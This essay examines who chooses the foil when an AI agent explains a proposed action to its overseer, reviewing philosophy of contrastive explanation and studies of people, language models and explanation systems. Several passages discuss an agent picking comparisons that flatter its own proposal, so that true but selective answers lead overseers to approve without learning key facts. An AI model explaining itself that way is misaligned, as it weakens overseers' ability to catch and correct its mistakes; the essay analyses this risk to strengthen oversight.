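# Who chooses the foil when an AI agent explains a decision to its overseer

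## What a foil is and who can supply it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Its overseer is the person who must approve, correct or stop those actions. Overseers often ask an agent why it proposes to do something, and the agent usually answers by comparing the proposal, explicitly or implicitly, with something else it could do. Philosophers call that alternative the foil. The agent needs different reasons to explain its proposal against different foils, so it matters who chooses the foil.

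Suppose that on Tuesday afternoon an agent that looks after a company's servers asks permission to migrate the customer database to a new machine that night. It plans to shut the database down for an hour and copy it across. The overseer types "Why?"

One true answer is that the old machine's disk will be full in nine days. This explains why the agent proposes migrating tonight rather than not at all, but not why it proposes tonight rather than Sunday, when the disk will still have room. For that, the overseer needs to know that a billing job uses the database all day on Sunday, while tonight the database is idle. Neither fact explains why the agent proposes a shutdown rather than another method, such as copying the database while it keeps running. It proposes a shutdown because the old software cannot pass on its changes as they happen.

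The fact is the decision or action that someone wants explained, here the plan to migrate tonight using a shutdown. Each "rather than" introduces a foil. The contrast class is the whole set of alternatives against which a "why" question needs an answer. A contrastive explanation gives only what made the difference between the fact and the foil. The overseer who typed "Why?" probably had an unstated alternative in mind, which is an implicit foil.

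### Why the reason depends on the foil

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed the idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980) using the question of why Adam ate the apple, and credited earlier work by Bengt Hansson, Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden. For van Fraassen, the full question is "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is the contrast class. An answer must give information that favours P over the others.

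Sometimes no such information exists. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. That answer fails if someone asks why he has paresis just after learning that every member of his country club has untreated syphilis. The contrast class is now the club's members, and syphilis does not distinguish him from the others.

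Van Fraassen adds that context also settles what kind of reason is relevant. After a fatal car crash, a physician cites the haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. These answers don't simply add up to a bigger one, because the planner holds the state of the car fixed and imagines a different street, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Similarly, whoever picks an agent's foil also picks what to treat as settled. An agent that explains why a migration should happen tonight rather than Sunday takes for granted that it will happen and will involve a shutdown. An overseer who follows the argument closely may well stop thinking about either assumption.

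If van Fraassen is right, an agent can't escape the problem by disclosing everything. He writes that even an omniscient being would only have the information needed to answer any particular "why" question, and that this information is not in itself an explanation. The same is true of a complete log of an agent's computation.

Hansson proposed a probabilistic test for whether a reason "favours" one alternative. An answer A is good if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. Van Fraassen points out that irrelevant answers can pass this test. Nearly everyone with a cold who takes vitamin C recovers, so "he took vitamin C" would count as a good explanation of a recovery even if the vitamin does nothing.

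Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that people explain an event by giving its causes, and his Difference Condition identifies the causes that explain a contrast. His later book, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, requires anyone explaining why P rather than Q to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q" (quoted in Lyons's 2006 review). This difference consists of something that helped to cause P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q".

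Let P be the migration tonight and Q the migration on Sunday. The idle database meets the Condition because it is a cause of the agent's choosing tonight and nothing corresponds to it on Sunday, when the billing job runs. The filling disk is also a cause of the proposal, but it does not meet the Condition because the disk will still be filling on Sunday.

The Condition also rules out some more plausible bad answers. Suppose the agent says it chose tonight because the company allows maintenance tonight, but the company allows maintenance on Sunday too. The maintenance slot then does not explain why the agent chose tonight rather than Sunday. It still passes a test proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a contrastive explanation needs a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Tonight's slot would not have caused a migration on Sunday.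 Lipton made this objection to Lewis's test in *Making a Difference*, using Lewis's own example. An invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too.

Lipton admits that his account has gaps, two of which matter here. First, it works smoothly only when there are two actual instances to compare, such as two patients, one of whom fell ill. If the agent migrates the database tonight, nobody will ever carry out the Sunday migration, so the overseer has to rely on the agent's forecast of how it would have gone. Second, a fact and a foil seldom differ in just one way, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when some differences favor the fact and others favor the foil. If two experienced engineers are on duty on Sunday and none tonight, the overseer would want to know that. But the explanation "The billing job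 runs on Sunday" would still meet the Difference Condition, which requires an explanation to cite a cause of the choice but not to mention anything that counts against it.

### Answering the wrong foil

In a well-known story, someone asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies, "Because that's where the money is." Sutton denied in his autobiography that he ever said it, but philosophers still use the story. In Garfinkel's version, as retold in Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a priest wants to know why Sutton robs rather than making an honest living, and Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner stores. His answer is true, but it addresses a misidentified foil, an alternative other than the one the asker had in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) open *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* with the same story, then test how people guess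 a foil that the asker has not stated.

The priest can tell that the answer missed his question, but the overseer of the database may not notice when this happens to her. If she asks "Why tonight?", meaning "Why tonight rather than Sunday?", and the agent replies that the disk is filling up, the reply seems to answer her question and even sounds urgent. She could approve the plan without learning about the billing job or the engineers.

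### How the idea reached AI

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this work to the attention of people who build AI systems. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The first of the survey's four major findings is that explanations are contrastive. Some AI researchers had already worked on "why not?" questions, but Miller found that most of them had not looked for the difference between the actual outcome and the foil. A full explanation of each leaves the asker to find that difference.

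Miller also distinguishes foils from counterfactuals. Both involve something that did not happen, but a foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual, in Miller's usage, is a case in which one of the causes is missing. A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's decision therefore gives a change of input that would have changed the output, such as "With 200 gigabytes more free space, I would not have proposed a migration tonight." A contrastive explanation starts from a different output, say a migration on Sunday, and explains why the system produced the actual one instead. One explanation can do both, as in "If there were no billing job on Sunday, I would have chosen Sunday." But a counterfactual explanation need not specify the alternative. An overseer who hears about the 200 gigabytes doesn't learn whether the agent would then have migrated on Sunday, next month or never.

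Some philosophers doubt that every "why" question has a foil. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (Temple 1988) argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" are equivalent when properly understood. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. This dispute seems to matter less for oversight than for the theory of explanation, because someone deciding whether to allow an action is choosing between alternatives, however she words her question.

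The contrastive view helps designers because the system only has to find what differs between two cases, which is often easier than giving every cause, and because a person who names a foil reveals which part of the system she doesn't understand. But people often just ask "Why X?", and Miller warns that getting the foil out of them "may be difficult or even infeasible". Reading the question as "Why P rather than not-P?" doesn't solve this, because Lipton showed that a full answer would have to give all the causes of P. Not-P covers every alternative, which in the database case includes Sunday, the other method, doing nothing, and options nobody has mentioned. Miller concludes that in some applications the system will have to infer the foil, perhaps from what the asker would find abnormal, or even from gaze and gestures.

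An agent that can hold a conversation has the simpler option of asking "Rather than what?" This helps only if the overseer has the relevant alternative in mind. Suppose half of the old disk holds log files that nobody needs, and deleting them would free enough space to make the migration unnecessary this year. The filling disk is as good a reason to delete the logs as to migrate, so it cannot explain why the agent chose to migrate rather than delete them. (In Miller's parallel example, a woman opens a door because she is hot, which doesn't explain why she left the air conditioning off.) But the overseer will notice this only if she thinks of deleting the logs. If she doesn't, her problem is unawareness of the option rather than uncertainty about whether it is any good.

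### Who can choose

The foil can come from at least six places:

- The agent guesses which alternative the overseer expected. If it guesses Sunday, it talks about the billing job.
- The agent follows a rule of its own, such as always comparing its plan with the one it ranked second. Whether the agent guesses or follows a rule, the result is an agent-chosen foil.
- The agent shows several alternatives and leaves the overseer to decide which comparison matters.
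- The overseer names the alternative herself: "Why not Sunday?" This is an overseer-posed foil.
- The form of the request fixes the comparison. A prompt that offers only "approve" and "refuse" sets the plan against doing nothing, which is the no-action default.
- A third party supplies it. The company might require every migration request to include a comparison with freeing space on the old machine, or have a second reviewer propose an alternative.

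These sources can be combined, and none is obviously best. The overseer knows what puzzles her but may not know what other options the agent had. The agent may know far more about those options but still misjudge what she needs to hear, or it may benefit from a comparison that makes its decision look good.

The best test of an explanation for an overseer is whether it helps her approve more of the actions she ought to approve and stop more of those she ought to stop. Researchers often measure trust or satisfaction as well, but a satisfying explanation can worsen overreliance, which is following an AI system's output when it is wrong or does not fit one's own needs. Miller recognises that the explainer may aim to win trust while the listener aims to understand, and even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the designers want people to "act in some positive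 way". Such an explanation would serve an overseer badly, because part of her job is to catch cases where the agent is wrong about which action is positive.

The choice of foil can produce such a result even if everything the agent says is true. The agent could compare tonight's migration with one at noon on a working day, when a shutdown would lock out every customer. Almost any plan looks sensible beside that one, so the overseer might well approve without learning about the engineers on Sunday or the log files.

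## An experiment on guessing the alternative behind a "why" question

When an overseer types only "Why?", the agent has to guess her foil before it can answer. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess the foil and whether large language models make the same guess.

The 200 participants, recruited online in the United States, all saw the same 15 vignettes (five short scenes in three versions each). In one scene, Sally opens a window. Its three versions differ in whether both Sally and Frank want cooler air or only Frank does, whether the window or the air conditioning works better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside.

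One group of 51 people then read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and had to pick what the asker meant. Did she mean why Sally opened it instead of Frank, instead of leaving it shut, or instead of turning on the air conditioning? The other three groups never saw the "why" question and judged the alternatives directly:

- 49 people read the scene without learning what Sally did, and chose what could happen next. This is their prior expectation.
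- 48 people learned that Sally opened the window, and chose the alternative closest to what happened.
- 52 people learned the same, and chose what could have happened instead. The authors call this hindsight expectation.

The authors wanted to know which of these three judgments best predicts how the first group read the question.

### Why hindsight matters

The 15 vignettes had three options each, for a total of 45. For each option, the authors compared the percentage of the first group who chose it as the foil with the percentage who chose it in each other group. The correlation was .58 for prior expectation, .62 for closeness and .82 for hindsight expectation, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, about twice as much as either of the others. In a second analysis, prior expectation predicted people's foil choices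 worse than giving each option a one-in-three chance.

This is a bit surprising, because prior and hindsight expectation were closely correlated (.86). They differ because the event gives readers new evidence. Suppose Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anything happens, Frank seems likely to act and the air conditioning seems the thing to use, so several alternatives come to mind. Once readers learn that Sally opened the window, they can guess that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour. That makes it less puzzling that she acted instead of Frank, but doesn't explain why she used the worse method.

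Something similar could happen with the database migration. Yesterday the overseer may have expected no migration. When she reads that the agent wants to migrate tonight, she may work out that the disk is filling up and wonder only about the timing. If so, an agent that relied on what she expected yesterday would explain why the migration is needed, when she wants to know why it should happen tonight.

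Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, give a mathematical version of this reasoning. They assume that people mostly ask "why?" when something surprises them. The explainer considers each picture of the world *m* that the asker might have, and weighs it by Bayes' rule:

P(*m*, given that she asked) ∝ P(she asks, given *m*) × P(*m*)

The first term on the right is high if the action would surprise someone who believed *m*. The explainer can also learn from earlier moments when the asker said nothing. In the experiment, Alice leads Bob through a small town to buy him a snack. In one case, Bob says nothing when they walk east but asks why when they turn south. People preferred Alice to answer that she doesn't need cash rather than that one of the shops is closed. Bob's earlier silence suggests that he already knows about the shop.

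The evidence for this part of the theory is fairly weak, though. The full model's fit to people's explanations fell only from .88 to .86 when Alice assumed that Bob knew of nothing unusual. An overseer's silence may also mean less than Bob's, because Bob was walking beside Alice, while the overseer may not have read the agent's earlier steps.

I would be cautious about the .82 too.

The question "What do you think could have happened instead?" comes close to asking for a foil, so the similar wording probably explains part of the match. The asker was also fictional, so there was no right answer about what she meant. The experiment therefore measures how much people agree on what a question means, rather than how often they read it correctly.

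### What the language models did

In their second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes and options to four language models. They collected 50 answers from each model for every question and allowed only single-letter answers.

| Model | Most frequent foil matched people's | Most frequent hindsight judgment matched people's | Variation in foil choices that the model's own hindsight judgments accounted for |
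|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3% |

Picking at random would match people's favourite foil in about 5 of the 15 vignettes, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance. The two stronger models did much better, but even Llama-3.1-70B favoured a different foil from most people in one vignette out of five.

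The experiment also compared the full spread of answers using cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more weight to the options that people chose. One half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half, Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. Giving each option an equal chance would score about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), which is better than any of the four models' scores. The likely reason is that the stronger models gave nearly the same answer all 50 times, even where people disagreed. One person might do that too if asked 50 times, so this doesn't prove that the models misread the questions. But an agent that behaves this way will settle on one foil and give the overseer no hint that her question was ambiguous.

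The last column of the table concerns whether judgments about what could have happened instead predict foil choices. Among people, these judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in which foil they chose. The link was much weaker in all four models, and in the second analysis none of a model's own judgments predicted its foil choices better than assuming that every foil was equally likely. A developer therefore can't check an agent's reading of "why" questions by asking what it thinks the overseer expected. The agent might name Sunday as the obvious alternative to tonight, then answer "Why tonight?" as if the overseer had asked why it should migrate at all.

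Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices follow likely word sequences, which overlap with human patterns, and don't rest on the same reasoning as people's choices. This goes further than their data, because they saw only single-letter answers, and a few confident mismatches can make a model that answers almost uniformly do very badly on the second analysis. They suggest having models write out their reasoning in future work, which would give better evidence.

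### Newer models and related tests

GPT-5.2 dates from 2025 and the other three models are older, so current models may well do better. The most similar tests of other models measure related skills rather than the choice of a foil.

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested whether models understand what speakers mean beyond their literal words, such as when "The kitchen is a bit warm" is a request to open a window. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% on English items written for the test and 86% on items based on existing dialogue. Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly later relative of the model that did best at guessing foils, scored 78% and 47%. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so Gemini's scores don't depend on long deliberation. A model this good at understanding indirect requests can probably guess some implicit foils, but its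 lower score on the dialogue-based items, some of which came from a scripted television sitcom, is a reason not to assume it has mastered them.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) comes closer, because it tests how well people and models infer what a speaker implies by a question. "Have you done your homework?" means one thing from a stern father and another from a panicked classmate. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. Asking the models to explain themselves before answering made little difference. These scores probably understate the models' general ability, since Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them. Still, models sometimes read hostility into a harmless question. When an older sibling offered to carry some shopping, people understood it as an offer of help, while a model interpreted it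 as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." An agent that made the same mistake could take an overseer's curiosity about a plan's timing for an objection to the whole plan, and defend the plan instead of explaining the timing.

An agent that is unsure of the foil could ask, but older models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions with more than one possible meaning. Most of the models could often recognise the ambiguity when asked to look for it. When asked just to answer, they almost always did so, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant documents made them ask even less. That could be a problem for agents, which usually work with plenty of documents, though newer models may behave differently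 and results from factual questions may not carry over to "why" questions.

### Foils that are easy to answer

Besch and Gerstenberg also suggest that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation, which would bias their guesses towards "answerable contrasts". They leave this hypothesis for future work. Their experiments couldn't detect such a bias because participants only had to say what the "why" question meant, not answer it.

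If the bias exists, it would matter more when an agent explains its own proposal than when a bystander explains why Sally opened a window. The bystander has no stake in whether Sally's choice looks sensible. But an agent's good answer to "Why this rather than that?" is usually a reason to prefer its proposal, so an agent biased toward foils it can answer well would tend to choose comparisons that make its proposal look better.

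If the agent takes "Why tonight?" to mean "Why migrate at all?", it can point to the filling disk. If the foil is Sunday, the answer is messier, because the agent has to weigh the billing job against the two engineers on duty. It can't choose deleting the old log files as the foil if it never thought of that option. The agent can end up with the easy comparison without intending to deceive anyone, just by resolving an ambiguous question in favour of the version it can answer well.

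The bias has some justification in ordinary conversation. People tend to ask questions they think the other person can answer, so an answerable foil may be more likely to be the intended one. This reasoning applies less well to oversight, because an overseer often asks "why?" to find out whether there is a good answer.

The theory of cooperative explanation doesn't remove the worry either. In Chandra and colleagues' model, Alice says only true things and tries to make her actions less surprising to Bob. That helps if Alice's route is good. But an overseer sometimes needs to stay surprised, because her surprise may be the first sign of a mistake.

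A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could keep the scene and the question the same, give some explainers a good answer for one foil and others a good answer for another, and see whether the two groups interpret the question differently. They could then repeat the test with an agent explaining its own choice, to see whether the effect is larger.

Research on people shows that explaining one's own choice can change which contrast seems relevant. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) describes experiments that McGill published in 1989. When asked "Why did your roommate choose chemistry?", people tended to point to something about the roommate, but when asked why they had chosen chemistry themselves, they tended to point to something about chemistry. The difference shrank greatly when the question was "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" Hilton attributes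 the original difference to the implicit focus of the questions.

If agents respond as McGill's participants did, an agent asked "Why did you choose a shutdown?" will talk about the database software. The overseer may instead want to know why this agent chose a shutdown when another agent, or an engineer, would have copied the database while it was running. The answer might be an outdated instruction in the agent's settings. McGill studied people rather than AI systems, but the effect of adding "in particular" suggests that a few extra words in the question can change the explanation.

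### From Sally's window to an overseer's question

Besch and Gerstenberg gave their participants three foils to choose from, but in a real conversation the explainer has to come up with the candidates first. Besch and Gerstenberg cite research in which people facing open-ended decisions first thought of valuable options that resembled one another, and only later of more distant and less valuable ones. An agent may therefore never consider the overseer's foil, and a multiple-choice test can't detect that mistake. The experiment also used everyday scenes, such as opening windows and walking a dog, where most people agree on what is normal, but they may not agree on what is normal when moving a database.

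The most serious limit for oversight is probably that participants were told to assume the asker knew everything about the scene that they knew. An overseer usually knows less than the agent about the details of its work. Suppose she asks "Why tonight?" about a migration, and the agent assumes that she knows about Sunday's billing job, as it does. It will conclude that she can't have expected a Sunday migration, and look for some other meaning in her question. But she may be asking about Sunday because she has never heard of the billing job. The agent would then miss the right foil unless it kept track of what she knows as well as what is true.

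*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* identifies three situations in which agents can give contrastive explanations without inferring the foil from an open question: only two decisions are possible, the contrast is always the same, or people have time to state it. Besch and Gerstenberg also advise that people using systems such as chatbots may need to state the foil. An overseer would then type "Why tonight rather than Sunday?" instead of "Why tonight?"

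## A household robot that compares its action with an unexpected alternative

After an overseer asks "Why tonight rather than Sunday?", the agent still has to work out which of its reasons are relevant to Sunday. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives an exact procedure for this and tests the resulting answers on people.

The procedure is for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which predate agents built on language models. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Programmers write all its possible plans in advance, along with the conditions for each, so software can read the agent's reasons directly from the program.

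### Six reasons or two

A goal-plan tree sets out the options. The main goal is at the top, subgoals branch off below it, and single actions are at the tips. At some branching points the agent has to do everything below, and at others it picks one branch. Winikoff's example, which comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, is an agent that wants coffee at a university and can get it in three ways:

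- The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and the machine needs a staff card. The agent gets its own card or a colleague's, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- A colleague called Ann has free, decent coffee in her office, but the agent can only get it when she is in.
- A shop sells good coffee, which costs money.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the method gives six reasons, drawn from the goals above that action in the tree, the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences (which Winikoff calls "valuings") for what it chose over other available options. If the question adds "instead of a colleague's card", the method gives only two of those reasons.

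| Reason for getting its own card | Does it survive the foil "a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|
| It wants to get kitchen coffee | No, both cards serve this goal |
| A staff card is available | No, both options depend on this |
| Ann is not in her office | No, this bears on the earlier choice of the kitchen |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, for the same reason |
| It has its own card | Yes |
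| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The filter removes reasons based on their position in the tree. Both cards branch off from "get a staff card", so it drops any reason that only explains how the agent reached that point.

The filter also removes whatever made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that someone who asks about one action found nothing odd in the earlier ones. Alice, in Chandra and colleagues' work, made a similar inference from Bob's silence. The inference is just as doubtful here when the asker is an overseer.

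One of the two remaining reasons, that the agent has its own card, is questionable. A colleague's card was also available, so under Lipton's Difference Condition this doesn't explain choosing one over the other. The other reason, "I preferred my own card", nearly restates the choice. Designers can improve on this by recording the effects of each option in the tree. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff and colleagues record quality, cost and distance. Their agent can then explain that it chose the kitchen's coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop, even though the coffee was worse and quality matters most to it. An overseer would learn more from that answer because it includes a point against the choice.

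### When the asker names no foil

Besch and Gerstenberg's participants had to guess which foil the asker meant. Winikoff's method avoids guessing by answering against all of them. It finds every valid foil, works out the reasons for each, and gives the union, which means that it includes any reason that bears on at least one foil. If E(X/f) is the set of reasons for doing X rather than f, the answer to a bare "Why X?" is

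E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), taken over every valid foil f.

The union is at least as long as the longest answer to any single foil, and in the coffee example it is identical to the full explanation. When the robot gets its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Under Winikoff's definitions, the answer to the office foil already includes all six reasons, even the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, which has nothing to do with the office.

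An agent that works this way can't pick the wrong foil from its tree, but the overseer has to find the reason she wanted herself. In the database case, she would get the filling disk, the billing job and the limits of the old software in one list. The list would probably become unmanageable if it grew from six reasons to forty.

### Which alternatives count as foils

Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent didn't do but could have done in place of what it did. Checking this would require searching through possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff instead uses a simpler rule that the action and the foil must lie on different branches of a point where the agent chooses one branch, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. Going to Ann's office qualifies even though she is out, because the rule doesn't depend on whether an option's conditions held. Taking a coffee pod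 from her office doesn't qualify, because the agent would have to go there first.

Taken literally, this shortcut's definition returns no reasons when someone asks "Why did you go to the kitchen?" Going to the kitchen is the second step on its branch, after getting a card, so it has no valid foils and the union is empty. The filter could still handle "Why the kitchen instead of the shop?", but an overseer who looks in halfway through a plan may well ask the shorter question.

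A more serious limit is that an option missing from the agent's tree can never be a foil. If the programmers never included deleting old log files as an option, the union over "every" foil contains nothing about them. The overseer can't fix this by naming the option, because the filter has to find the foil in the tree before it can compare anything. The answer covers only the alternatives the programmers thought of, but an overseer who reads a long list of reasons could easily assume it covers every alternative.

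In Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan*, the user names the foil and the system searches the agent's library of prewritten plans for one that contains it. In their example, a household robot orders five beers instead of getting one from the fridge. The explanation identifies the logged moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge, which an overseer can check. If several plans contain the foil, the system picks the one whose conditions most resemble those of the plan the robot followed, so the system may choose the version of the foil even though the user named it. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the user may not know the relevant foil, and they leave proposing foils to future work.

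Agents built on language models usually have no such tree. They can come up with options that no programmer wrote down, so there is no fixed list of foils to take the union over. Winikoff suggests adapting the method to other agents by building a graph of their observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. This graph would show what an agent tends to do, but it might omit options the agent has never tried.

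### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes each. For every action in a tree, a program compared the number of reasons in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, so the difference in length increased as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two ready-made trees, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

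These figures cover only questions with a single stated foil. The test didn't measure the union, so it doesn't show how much an agent saves when the overseer just asks "Why?"

### What people made of the answers

Winikoff then ran an online study with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three written scenarios. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. Of 161 responses, Winikoff dropped 30 for failing at least one attention check and another 27 because their short and long trust ratings disagreed too much. That left 104, or about 35 per group. The trust results warrant some caution because the second exclusion was based on the main outcome and removed a fifth of the people who had passed the attention checks.

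At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. People preferred the contrastive explanation when the robot took ingredients from the cupboard ("because all the ingredients are at home") and when it mixed them by hand ("because I do not have a mixer"). They preferred the full explanation when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and when the drone flew towards a charging station. They had no significant preference in the other two drone scenarios.

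The trust ratings favoured contrastive explanations more consistently. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant.

People who got no explanation reported median trust of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. This was higher than with full explanations and lower than with contrastive ones, though none of these differences was significant. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations between passages, but this doesn't change the order.) Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust, but the significant result was about whether the system "did what it should". In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident of this than people who got the full one.

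### The pancake that nobody threw

The spatula scenario is the study's best evidence on misidentified foils. The full explanation was that the first side of the pancake was ready, the robot wanted to cook pancakes, and it had a spatula. The contrastive explanation was only "I did this because I have a spatula."

The foil behind this answer was flipping the pancake by throwing it. A pancake has to be ready before anyone flips it by either method, so the filter removed readiness as a reason. But someone watching the robot is more likely to wonder why it flipped the pancake now instead of waiting, and it did so because the first side was ready. The answer also never mentioned throwing, so participants could not tell what the robot was comparing its action with.

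Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full explanation because they hadn't considered throwing. This is plausible, but he offers it after seeing the results, and participants weren't asked which alternative they had in mind.

The charging scenario seems to fit the same account. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low. Its contrastive answer was that it flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". Most people would presumably want to know why it wasn't guiding the rescuer. The low battery explains that, but the contrastive answer left it out. In the two scenarios where people preferred contrastive answers, the foils (going out for ingredients and using a mixer) are easy to guess. Still, people may have preferred whichever answer contained the most important reason, whatever foil they had in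 mind. Asking them for their foil before showing the answers would help distinguish these accounts.

For oversight, the quality ratings are more worrying than the preferences. People who saw only the spatula answer or only the charging answer didn't rate its quality significantly lower than other people rated the full explanation. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference. But people seem to have noticed the missing reason mainly when they could compare the two answers side by side, and an overseer normally sees just one.

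A larger experiment also found that missing reasons are hard to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI-written explanation each, for a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. 69% of people reported an error when the explanation contradicted itself, 66% when it contained invented details, and only 39% when it skipped a critical step. When the explanation was sound, 16% reported an error. An explanation that answers the wrong foil is likely to be similarly hard to catch.

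### What trust in a faultless robot can show

The robot and the drone acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so Winikoff counts higher trust as a success. But a study with no wrong actions can't show whether the answers help an overseer catch such actions.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Suppose an overseer approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and contrastive answers raise her approval of good plans to 90%. That's an improvement if her approval of bad plans stays at 30%, but if it rises to 60%, she has become worse at telling good plans from bad. Winikoff's trust ratings would look the same in both cases.

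The lower confidence after full explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations put people off. But reading the reasons may also have made people more careful, which would be useful when the robot makes a mistake.

Research with faulty AI systems gives some support to this worry. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled an AI model's wrong predictions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people's trust in the AI correlated with their agreement with its verdict (.82), and people who trusted it more were less likely to report errors (−.45).

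Explanations may still raise trust in other settings. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar trust scale for loan decisions and found the lowest trust when people got no explanation (2.98 out of 5, against 4.22 with interactive explanations). That study included both a good and a bad AI system, which makes it a better model for research on oversight. Researchers can also measure how often people rely on the AI, as *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) does, instead of asking how they feel. For oversight, they would need to count reliance on right and wrong outputs separately.

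Suppose instead that the robot wrongly believes the first side is ready and flips a raw pancake. Both the full explanation and a contrastive answer to "Why now rather than in a minute?" include that false belief, so an overseer who can see the pan could catch the mistake. But "because I have a spatula" is still true, and checking it would not help her find out whether the pancake was ready. The choice of foil therefore affects which of the agent's beliefs she can check.

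Like Besch and Gerstenberg, Winikoff suggests having the user state the foil. A study could include some raw pancakes and let participants stop the robot, to test whether stating the foil helps them catch mistakes as well as whether they like the answers.

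## An exercise adviser that predicts the user's alternative, draws one at random or asks for it

Winikoff's pancake robot compared flipping with throwing because throwing was in its plan tree, although people reading the scenario had probably never thought of it. A system could instead predict what its user would have chosen and use that as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried this with an exercise adviser in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, comparing predicted foils with random ones and with the user's own answer.

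### Taking the foil from the model or from people

Earlier systems often took the foil from the model they were explaining. A good example is the foil tree, which van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*. It explains a classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as flowers into species. The method works in four steps:

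1. It takes the foil from the user's question or, if the user named none, uses the class that the classifier ranked second.
2. It collects cases similar to the one in question and labels them with the classifier's own predictions.
3. It trains a small decision tree on these cases to tell the foil class from everything else. The case in question ends up at one tip of the tree, called a leaf.
4. It finds the nearest leaf that stands for the foil class. The explanation consists of the tests that lead to that leaf but not to the first one.

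If a user asks why a flower is a Setosa rather than a Versicolor, the answer mentions petal width and sepal width but not the other two measurements. On three standard datasets, the explanations averaged only 1.33 tests.

The system chooses both a class and a leaf. A user who names the class still doesn't control which leaf the system uses, and the nearest one may cover only a few cases or classify them badly. Van der Waa and colleagues also concede that the second most likely class may not be the contrast the user wants.

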